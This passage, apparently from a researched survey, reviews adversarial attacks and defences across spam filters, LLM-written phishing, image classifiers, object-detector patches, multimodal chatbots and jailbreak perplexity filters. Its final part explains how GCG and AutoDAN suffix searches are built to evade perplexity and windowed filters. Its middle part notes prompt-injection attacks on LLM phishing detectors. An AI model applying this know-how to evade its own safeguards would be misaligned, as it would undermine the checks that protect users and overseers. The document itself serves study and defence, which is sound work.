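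Graham-Cumming proposed cutting off the feedback. Spammers can learn whether the filter let a message through from delivery errors, or from remote images that load when someone opens the message, and a mail service can block both. Blocking them is sensible, but it doesn't stop a spammer who has an account on the service and can look in the inbox. Lowd and Meek also considered making the filter's answers slightly random, but concluded that an attacker could repeat each query and average the results.

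Lowd and Meek's comparison of the two filters shows the risk of choosing a defence by its accuracy on ordinary mail. At the same false-positive rate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single well-chosen word could provide almost two-thirds of the change in score needed to disguise a typical spam message. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, and attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words. That version was still easier to attack than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

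### Retraining as the reply

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They split their test messages into two halves of 5,000, added good words to the spam in one half, retrained the filters on that half, and tested them on the other.

Before retraining, adding words found by the thorough method cut the spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87%, and the spam that maximum entropy blocked by 99.9%. Retraining restored both filters, because a word that spammers overuse no longer indicates legitimate mail. Naive Bayes then blocked slightly more of the disguised spam than it had originally blocked of the undisguised spam, and maximum entropy blocked almost exactly as much.

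This is a strong result against words the filter has already seen in spam. But Lowd and Meek did not query the retrained filters to find new good words, so they tested the defence with an attack set that was no longer changing. They said they were assuming, and hoping, that a filter can learn faster than spammers can find new lists of good words.

Retraining can also do harm, because a filter retrained on spam full of ordinary words may start to count those words against legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study from Dalhousie University in which common English words in the spam reduced the share of blocked messages that were spam from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

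Another approach is to change how the filter combines evidence. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter that sorted the words of each message into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups. It classified each group separately and blocked the message if any group looked like spam. This put good words in their own group, where they could no longer offset the spam-like words.

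Jorgensen and colleagues added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in their tests. The detection rate of ordinary naive Bayes fell from 98% to 50%. Since the other half of the spam was unchanged, nearly all of the disguised messages probably got through. The new filter's detection rate fell only from 96% to 93%. In another test, they assumed that the spammer knew exactly which words the filter used, and they added all the good ones to every spam message. The new filter's detection rate then fell to 74%, and it blocked much more legitimate mail. Naive Bayes detected less than 6% of the spam. They considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes.

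Researchers also tried making the filter ignore legitimate-looking and neutral words. Adding good words to spam then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 76% of spam, even without an attack. Good words make the filter vulnerable, but they also provide much of the information it needs to recognise honest mail.

### Planning for the disguise

A retrained filter learns from disguised spam only after some of it has arrived. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a filter might anticipate the disguise.

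They start with the spammer's problem. Every change to a message has a cost, because it makes the message longer or weakens the pitch, and delivery is worth a certain amount. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest changes that satisfy

total reduction in score ≥ original score − threshold

and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the four-word example, the message with "claim" and "prize" must lose at least 4.1 − 2.3 = 1.8. Adding "attached" takes off only 1.6, which is too little, but "meeting" takes off 2.3. If each added word costs the same, the cheapest disguise is "meeting".

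A filter that knows this can work backwards. When message x′ arrives, it should ask how much spam the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ arrives, given spam) = sum of P(x, given spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

By the frequencies in the table, about 6 in a million spam messages contain "claim", "prize" and "meeting" (3% × 4% × 0.5%), against 1 in a million legitimate ones. The odds that such a message is spam are six to one, so ordinary naive Bayes lets it through. But about 1,200 in a million spam messages contain "claim" and "prize", and the spammer would now add "meeting" to all of these. A filter that accounts for this calculates odds of about 1,200 to one and blocks the message.

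Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. These are their results with the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at ten times that for letting spam through:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends spam unchanged | 94 of 481 | not tested |
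| Adds up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The new filter missed 93 spam messages disguised with added words, about as many as naive Bayes had missed when there was no disguise. It also blocked no legitimate messages, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two.

This gain depends on assumptions that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. The filter is given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer knows the original filter exactly but doesn't realise that it has changed. Oddly, the filter also classes an undisguised message with "claim" and "prize" as legitimate, on the assumption that no spammer would have sent it in that form. This helps to explain why it blocked less legitimate mail, but it also means that a defence built to catch disguised spam would let through a spammer who didn't bother with the disguise.

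Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the filter take turns adapting over several rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest decisions. When the spammer could only add words, the game never stabilised. The filter learned to discount the current good words, the spammer switched to others, and the old ones later became useful again. The filter that anticipated the spammer's changes did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels.

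### Phishing mail rewritten by language models

Good-word attacks leave the original pitch in place. An attacker with a language model can instead rewrite the whole message in the style of ordinary mail. Most tests of this use phishing, in which a message poses as something trustworthy to get the recipient to hand over passwords or money. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing written by language models was closer to legitimate mail in its word use than older phishing was.

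Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, measured what this does to filters. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 old phishing emails, first with a plain instruction and then with three examples of successful rewriting to follow. The rewritten messages asked for the same things but replaced alarming language with the tone of a routine account notice. The filters missed this many of the 600:

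| Filter | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Gmail's detection rate fell from 98% to 81%, and naive Bayes's fell from 95% to 70%. Gmail still blocked 27 of 600 legitimate messages, because nobody had changed the legitimate mail. An operator who watched only false alarms would therefore have missed the drop in detection.

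Language models of the time were also worse at detecting rewritten emails. On a separate set of 400 fraud emails, GPT-4 missed 1 of the originals and 35 of the versions rewritten with examples, while Gemini missed 14 originals and 89 rewritten versions. Retraining helped again, with three conventional filters becoming 10% to 13% more accurate on rewritten phishing after Afane and colleagues added such messages to the training data.

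Filters and language models have changed since these results, and more recent tests show large differences between detectors. In *SoK*, a survey they have since updated, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten published or commercial detectors on newer material, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while one weak detector improved from 0.22 to 0.27. The two kinds of phishing came from different collections, so differences other than who wrote the messages may also have contributed to the gap.

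A second comparison avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages produced by different rewriting methods. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the method mainly swapped words for synonyms, and 0.46 when a language model was fairly free to rephrase the message. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. A developer who tested ScamLLM only with synonyms would have had no hint of this drop, much as a tester in 2004 would have learned little from testing with random words.

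SecureNet's detection rate also varied with the language model that wrote the phishing. It caught only 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model, but did well on those that Llama and Ministral models wrote from the same instructions. Chen and colleagues also looked at phishing that SecureNet caught but a leading commercial detector missed. Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in these messages than in those both detectors caught, and requests to log in or submit information were also rarer. The detectors may still rely on the obvious signs of older phishing.

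Some newer detectors have held up well. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025, since updated) took 3,300 real emails and added six rewritten versions of each, making 23,100 in total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was up to two percentage points more accurate on the rewritten messages than on the originals, while Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, was less accurate on them. When given only the subject and text, Gemini accepted 33 phishing emails as legitimate, compared with 1,190 for Qwen.

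Part of that difference comes from how readily each model labels a message phishing. Gemini wrongly labelled 398 legitimate messages phishing, and Qwen only 29. When Toth and colleagues also supplied the sender, links and names of attachments, Gemini's errors fell to 13 missed phishing emails and 215 false alarms. The improvement may be smaller in real use, because a language model had invented many of these details under rules that gave phishing messages deceptive web addresses.

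Gemini's result is still encouraging, because the rewritten messages kept their purpose but lost much of their original wording. However, Toth and colleagues varied the messages' length and the organisations they mentioned without trying to defeat either model. The attacks looked natural, but the set was static, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept revising a message until Gemini accepted it.

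*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) included attacks aimed at the detector. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 were up to 95% accurate on ordinary tests, but between 10% and 40% of the attacks succeeded. Some refined the wording of the phishing message, and others changed its language or used prompt injection. Language-model detectors introduced the weakness to prompt injection, because a naive Bayes filter can't follow instructions.

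Changing the language also changed the balance between missed phishing and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 89% of phishing in English and wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate mail. In Bangla, it caught all of the phishing but wrongly flagged 31% of legitimate mail.

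## Why did image-classifier defences fail after passing their own tests?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. From about 2016, researchers published many defences against adversarial images and reported good test results. Other researchers then broke most of these defences within the limits the defenders had set for the attacker. The classifiers are now obsolete, but the history is unusually well documented. In 2017, 2018 and 2020, small teams that each included the researcher Nicholas Carlini attacked a batch of defences and recorded why the original tests had missed the weaknesses.

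### How an attacker finds the change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and aeroplanes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker with full access to the classifier can calculate the gradient, which gives, for each number, how fast the classifier's error grows as that number increases.

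Tiny changes add up if each one goes in the harmful direction. Suppose an image's 3,072 pixel values run from 0 to 1, and changing one by a full unit shifts the classifier's score by 0.05 on average. Changing all of them by 8/255, or about 0.031, then shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8, although no single pixel looks different.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

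x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed, and the sign keeps only the direction of each change. A single step works well if the error keeps growing in that direction, but badly if the error soon starts to shrink. An iterated attack takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling any number that has moved further than ε back to that limit.

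Consider an invented image with only two pixels. The attacker changes them by a and b, neither of which may exceed 1, and the wrong label leads the right one by

margin = −1 + 2a − 3a² + b

The label flips when the margin rises above zero. At the start, the margin grows with both a and b, so the one-step attack raises both by 1. The margin is then −1 + 2 − 3 + 1 = −1, exactly where it began. An iterated attack with steps of 0.25 does better:

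| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.06 |

After step 2, increasing a would reduce the margin, so the attack lowers a again and keeps raising b. A developer who had tested only the one-step attack would have recorded this image as safe.

### Ten detectors that recognised particular attacks

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect such images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. The second knows how the developers built and trained it but has to practise on a self-made copy. The third knows everything about it, including its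 internal parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One of these, a second neural network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with simple attacks such as the one-step method. Carlini and Wagner then used their own iterated attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a label of the attacker's choice. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the resulting images but also flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

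An attacker who knows about the detector can make evading it part of the goal. Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the alarm as one more label, next to "truck", "ship" and so on, with the score

alarm score = (1 + d) × highest ordinary score

where d is the detector's output, which is positive if it judges the image to be adversarial. Suppose an altered picture of a truck scores 4 for "truck" and 6 for "ship". If d is 0.5, the alarm scores 9 and wins. If d is −0.5, the alarm scores only 3, and "ship" wins. Any altered truck for which "ship" wins has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can look for one by running the ordinary attack on the combined system.

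This attack always succeeded against a detector that had been 98% accurate on handwritten digits when attackers didn't know the detector was there. It had to change the images only slightly more than it would have without a detector. An attacker who practised on a copy trained on different images still succeeded 98% of the time.

Several detectors relied on a supposed mark of adversarial images. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ranked by how much they vary across the collection. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial images contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than natural ones did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The usual attacks changed those pixels slightly. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, which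 have no blank border, the difference disappeared. The difference was therefore specific to MNIST, and even there an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the lowest-ranked patterns unchanged.

Another detector measured how closely an image resembled training images with the same label, on the theory that adversarial images would be less typical. It worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image looked more typical than its original 80% of the time.

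The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It caught 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack used the alarm score above, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Had they stopped there, their adaptive test would have seemed to confirm the defence. But combining the goals of fooling the classifier and avoiding the alarm in this way guided the search poorly. They looked instead for images that many versions of the classifier, each with different parts switched off, all mislabelled in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defence, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they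 had not completely broken.

### Defences that hid the way to the weakness

Iterated attacks then became standard in testing, and new defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but didn't remove the images that fooled the classifier.

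An example with a single pixel shows how this happens. Suppose a classifier receives a value u, and the wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by 10 × (u − 0.45). The defence rounds the pixel's true value x down to the nearest tenth before passing it on. x is originally 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1.

The classifier receives 0.4, so the margin is −0.5 and the label is right. If the attacker moves x to 0.41 or 0.43, the classifier still receives 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero, so a gradient attack has no direction in which to move x, and a tester would record a failed attack. But the attacker's limit easily allows x to be 0.50, and then the classifier receives 0.5, the margin is +0.5 and the label is wrong.

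The attacker can get around the rounding because the rounding changes x only slightly. The attacker chooses a direction by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives a slope of 10, and then checks the result with the rounding back in place. Steps of 0.02 take x from 0.42 to 0.50, where the label flips. Without the defence, x would only have had to reach 0.46, so the rounding makes the attack slightly harder, but not nearly as hard as it appeared in the first test.

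One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, worked in much the same way, replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked images with the correct labels. They reported 80% accuracy under changes of about 8/255, using an attack they had designed for the encoding. When *Obfuscated Gradients* replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack. The developers had trained it on attacks that were too weak.

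The defenders' own results showed that their test was too weak. Images prepared on a different model, without any access to the defence, reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. Extra access can only help an attacker, so the full-access attack must have been getting stuck before it found images that would fool the defence.

Other defences relied on randomness. One resized and padded each image at random, and its developers reported 33% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had considered it computationally impossible to attack a larger range of random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients* averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

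By the paper's count, six of the seven defences failed completely, meaning that each one alone kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at the tested limit. The seventh, Defense-GAN, failed partly. It used an image generator to redraw each handwritten digit before classifying it, and the attack succeeded 45% of the time. But the generator could draw digits that fooled the classifier, and a perfect version of the defence would have passed these on unchanged. Some attacks failed because the redrawing was imprecise, so the 55% of attacks that failed are a poor reason to trust the defence. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

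### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got around all of them. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

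| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network built to have useless gradients, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| Group of classifiers using an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Group of classifiers trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Blending each input with other images | 57% | 44% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
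| One adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The attacker could change each pixel value by about 8/255, except against the classifiers trained to differ from one another, where the limit was 0.01. The blending defence's remaining accuracy of 44% was only 1.5 percentage points above the 42.5% that its classifier scored without the defence.

The new attacks needed no new techniques, and they were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. For the classifiers trained to differ, the developers had run several iterated attacks but stopped each after only ten steps, which mostly explains why they measured 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Starting each attack from three random points reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of search reduced it to zero.

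In other cases the attack had the wrong objective. The defence with one detector per class accepted an image if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. Against one version of this defence, the developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which used up much of the permitted change unnecessarily. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, that version's accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%.

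Another defence was unreliable even without an attack. It sampled random numbers for each decision and misclassified unaltered handwritten digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

One detector among the thirteen is a particularly clear example of a defence that treats a feature of known attacks as a property of all attacks. It added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed more than they would for an ordinary picture. This test detected the standard attacks for opposite reasons. Attacks that minimise the change to the image stop just past the point where the label flips, so a little noise can flip it back. Attacks that maximise the error leave the classifier abnormally confident, and noise reduces that confidence sharply. The reported detection rate was 71%.

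Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by picking an unaltered photograph from another class and changing the attack image until the classifier's scores for it matched those for the photograph. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also made the images robust to noise, the attacks looked natural by the detector's measure, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary pictures.

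Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They also had to decide when to stop strengthening an attack. For the version with 37% accuracy in the table, doubling the number of steps and using ten starting points lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and the defence's simple design gave no sign of masked gradients. These are good reasons to think the 37% is roughly right, although ordinary adversarial training did better.

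### What a reliable detector would imply

Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.

Suppose the detector is robust around an original image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and for every image within distance ε of x it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Now an attacker submits x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works like this:

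1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label, which must be correct because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image x′ first, the detector's label for x′ is still correct, because the distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

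The search would take an infeasible amount of computation for any realistic network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr proposed it as a check on whether a claim is believable. When the proof appeared, the best classifiers had about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of 4/255. A detector claimed to be 90% accurate at 8/255 would imply an impractically slow classifier that is 90% accurate at 4/255, which would be a remarkable advance.

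Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector's reported results were equivalent to 75% accuracy at a distance where the implied classifier would have had to beat a record of 30%. Another team claimed to detect adaptive attacks on handwritten digits even when the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker could often replace the image with a real image of a different digit. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

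This does not prove that the 12 claims were false. Unlimited computation might make much more robust classifiers possible, and a good detector would then be less surprising. Tramèr thought this unlikely because, from the evidence, the main obstacle seemed to be a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, also fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

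### Ordinary pictures as attacks

In all of this work on images, the attacker had to start from a given picture and stay close to it. That rule makes robustness easy to measure, but few real attackers have to follow it, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They found no convincing example of a realistic situation in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can see. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can choose which picture to send and crop or recolour it.

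*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Brown, Carlini and colleagues, proposed a contest in which attacks did not have to stay within a distance ε of an original image. Attackers could submit any picture that people agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A defence could abstain when its confidence was low, but it lost if it confidently mistook one for the other. Without an original image to measure from, ε has no meaning, so guarantees and proofs that depend on it do not apply.

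Some unaltered photographs fool classifiers. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected photographs of everyday objects and animals from the internet and discarded those that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly. The remaining 7,500 make up ImageNet-A. Another classifier of the time labelled about 2% of them correctly, so they were hard for more than just ResNet-50.

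Nobody altered these photographs to fool a classifier, and for every model other than ResNet-50 they are a fixed test set. Later models have done far better. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021, labelled about 77% correctly. This progress on unusual photographs didn't make CLIP robust to deliberate pixel changes.

### Patches that look like pictures

A printed patch is a more practical attack than an invisible change to an image. The attacker holds or wears a pattern that stops a camera system from recognising them as a person. The pattern may look like coloured noise, but because people can see it, the attacker benefits from making it look ordinary, such as a picture of a dog or a cartoon.

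Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 94 types of patch. The table shows how well systems found people, on a scale where 100 is perfect, with no defence and with four defences that try to locate the patch and cover it up:

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 37 | 49 | 74 | 79 | 68 |
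| TC-EGA | 44 | 59 | 73 | 68 | 80 |
| AdvPatch | 34 | 52 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73 | 73 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71 | 71 | 85 | 74 | 81 |

NutNet raised the score by 31 to 38 points against the conspicuous patches but by only 7 to 10 against the natural-looking ones, where SAC made practically no difference. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences had learned what typical patches look like and missed patches that looked different.

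However, the natural-looking patches did much less damage even without a defence, so there was less for a defence to restore. For each of the four defences, the lowest score came from a conspicuous patch. An attacker facing NutNet would still do better with T-SEA, even though NutNet handles T-SEA well. In these tests, looking natural weakened a patch more than it helped the patch evade defences. That could change if someone designs a natural-looking patch that is as powerful as the conspicuous ones.

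The choice of measure mattered too. A developer who ranked the defences by how accurately they located patches would have chosen NAPGuard. But NutNet, which was only average at locating patches, reduced the attack success rate the most.

Retraining the defences on the new collection helped, as it had with spam. NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP rose from 71 to 86 on the test images. SAC's score rose from 4 to 71 against a type of patch that was missing from the training data, but another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18 to 22 against the same type.

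Zheng and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, which got past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. They attributed PAD's resistance to its large, complex image-segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate useful gradients. This kind of protection failed in 2018, so PAD is better described as unbroken than as robust. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches.

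It is more plausible that two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, can resist adaptive attacks. They look for properties that seem to make a patch work, such as an unusually dense and irregular pattern, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. But they offer only modest protection. Averaged over all the systems tested, Jedi raised the score from 31 to 59 and Zmask raised it to 57, compared with 77 for NutNet.

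### Old attacks on new models

Chatbots that accept images have made invisible pixel changes practically useful again. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that people now ask these models whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy. An invisible change is useful to an attacker here because the picture looks unaltered to the user, who has no reason to suspect that the model is responding to something else.

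Zhang and colleagues tested production models from early 2026, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors. Without access to the models' internals, they ran an ordinary iterated attack on several public versions of CLIP. They changed a photograph until CLIP's internal summary of it resembled that of a different picture or phrase, then showed the altered photograph to the commercial models. Researchers had proposed this technique in 2016.

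Zhang and colleagues altered portraits of ten celebrities so that each would pass for one of the other nine. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54%. The test excluded the Claude and GPT models because they refuse to identify people. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". Claude Opus 4.6 labelled them fake 37.5% of the time, GPT 5.4 did so 67.5% of the time, and a Gemini model did so every time.

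Eight photographs are too few to rank the models precisely. But the attack was not adapted to any particular model, so an attacker who could test and adjust the images would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack struggled with pictures of medicine packets, which needed changes four times as large as usual because models read printed text well. Some altered images also showed faint traces of the target that an attentive viewer could notice at high resolution.

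They did not test any defences and expect none to solve the problem soon. Even if a model resisted 95% of attempts, an attacker could try several versions in private and post only the one that worked. They see more promise in changing the system around the model. For example, a camera could sign its photographs cryptographically, tying each one to the device that took it. A model could also describe what it sees before giving a verdict, so that the user might notice a mismatch. When a model judged the safety of a medicine from an altered photograph, its longer answer revealed the attack because it named a different drug. That clue disappeared when the model was asked to answer in one sentence.

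## Why do filters that catch gibberish miss fluent jailbreaks?

In 2023, an automated search called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) produced adversarial suffixes that worked well but were easy to recognise. They were gibberish, so their perplexity was very high. They sat in one block at the end of an otherwise plain request, and they often stopped working if a few characters changed. Researchers soon targeted each weakness, with perplexity filters for the gibberish, Erase-and-Check for the block at the end, and SmoothLLM for the fragility.

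A harmful request in fluent English, wrapped in a story or a false pretext, may have none of these weaknesses.

### How a perplexity filter works

A language model reads text in tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how probable the actual tokens were:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n )

Here n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the nth root of the product of these probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, the product is 0.0025, its fourth root is about 0.22, and the perplexity is about 4.5. If the last two tokens are instead junk with a probability of 0.0001 each, the perplexity rises to about 178.

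The gap between ordinary text and GCG attacks was much larger than that. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2024) measured the perplexity of both with several models. On Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, Wikipedia text averaged 114 and harmful requests with GCG suffixes averaged 8,943. On one version of Mistral, another small model, the averages were 2,277 and 117,898. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore work well on Vicuna but block a lot of Wikipedia text on that version of Mistral.

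Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a request, so an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary text. Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens with a typical probability of 1/20, followed by 20 junk tokens with a typical probability of 1/5,000. Its perplexity is √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. With 380 ordinary tokens in front of the same junk, the perplexity is only about 26, barely above the 20 of ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues put irrelevant readable text in front of suffixes from their own search method, which cut the average perplexity from about 49,000 to about 1,200.

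A windowed filter prevents this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the whole prompt if any stretch scores too high. With windows of ten tokens, the junk in the example scores 5,000 however much ordinary text surrounds it. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into fixed chunks, which leaves a small gap, because a burst of ten junk tokens that falls half in one chunk and half in the next scores only 316 in each. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, closed the gap with a window that slides along one token at a time:

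score = highest value, over all windows of W tokens, of exp( −(sum of ln p in the window) ÷ W )

One of these windows always covers the whole burst.

### What the first tests found

The filters that Jain and colleagues tested caught nearly all GCG suffixes. Without a filter, the suffixes had succeeded on 96% of harmful requests to the model Guanaco and 79% of those to Vicuna. The windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, with a high of 16% on Guanaco, while the plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3%.

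The suffixes were also fragile. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts first, the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing removes the suffix but leaves the request, so it helps only if the model would refuse the request without the suffix.

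Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker a fair chance to adapt. They changed the search so that it minimised

(1 − w) × (failure to jailbreak the model) + w × (perplexity)

With the weight on perplexity, w, set to 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attacks worked hardly better than a plain request. With more weight on perplexity, they worked worse than one. This was surprising because, in a decade of work on images, a search for attacks could usually satisfy two goals at once.

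A test with shorter suffixes suggests that the search method was the obstacle. When Jain and colleagues cut the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 and left w at 0.1, the average success rate rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of attacks passing the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%. If success and evasion were independent, the share achieving both rose from about 5% to 17%. A threefold gain from such a simple change is hard to explain if fluency and success fundamentally conflict. Jain and colleagues limited their finding to the search methods then available and said that better ones might soon appear.

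### Could an attack be both fluent and successful?

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a less cautious view that other researchers had formed within weeks. They believed perplexity filters would deal with automated attacks. They also believed that only people could write readable jailbreaks, and that because people wrote few of them and often posted them online, companies could block the known ones.

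Zhu and colleagues thought this too optimistic and built a search that produced readable suffixes. GCG starts with a fixed-length string and swaps tokens anywhere in it, so changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. The new search generated text from left to right, as a language model does, and balanced readability against usefulness to the attack at every token. In many places ordinary English allows dozens of next words, so the search could choose one that helped the attack. When there was almost no choice (after "by inject", the next token is nearly always "ing"), it kept to the readable option.

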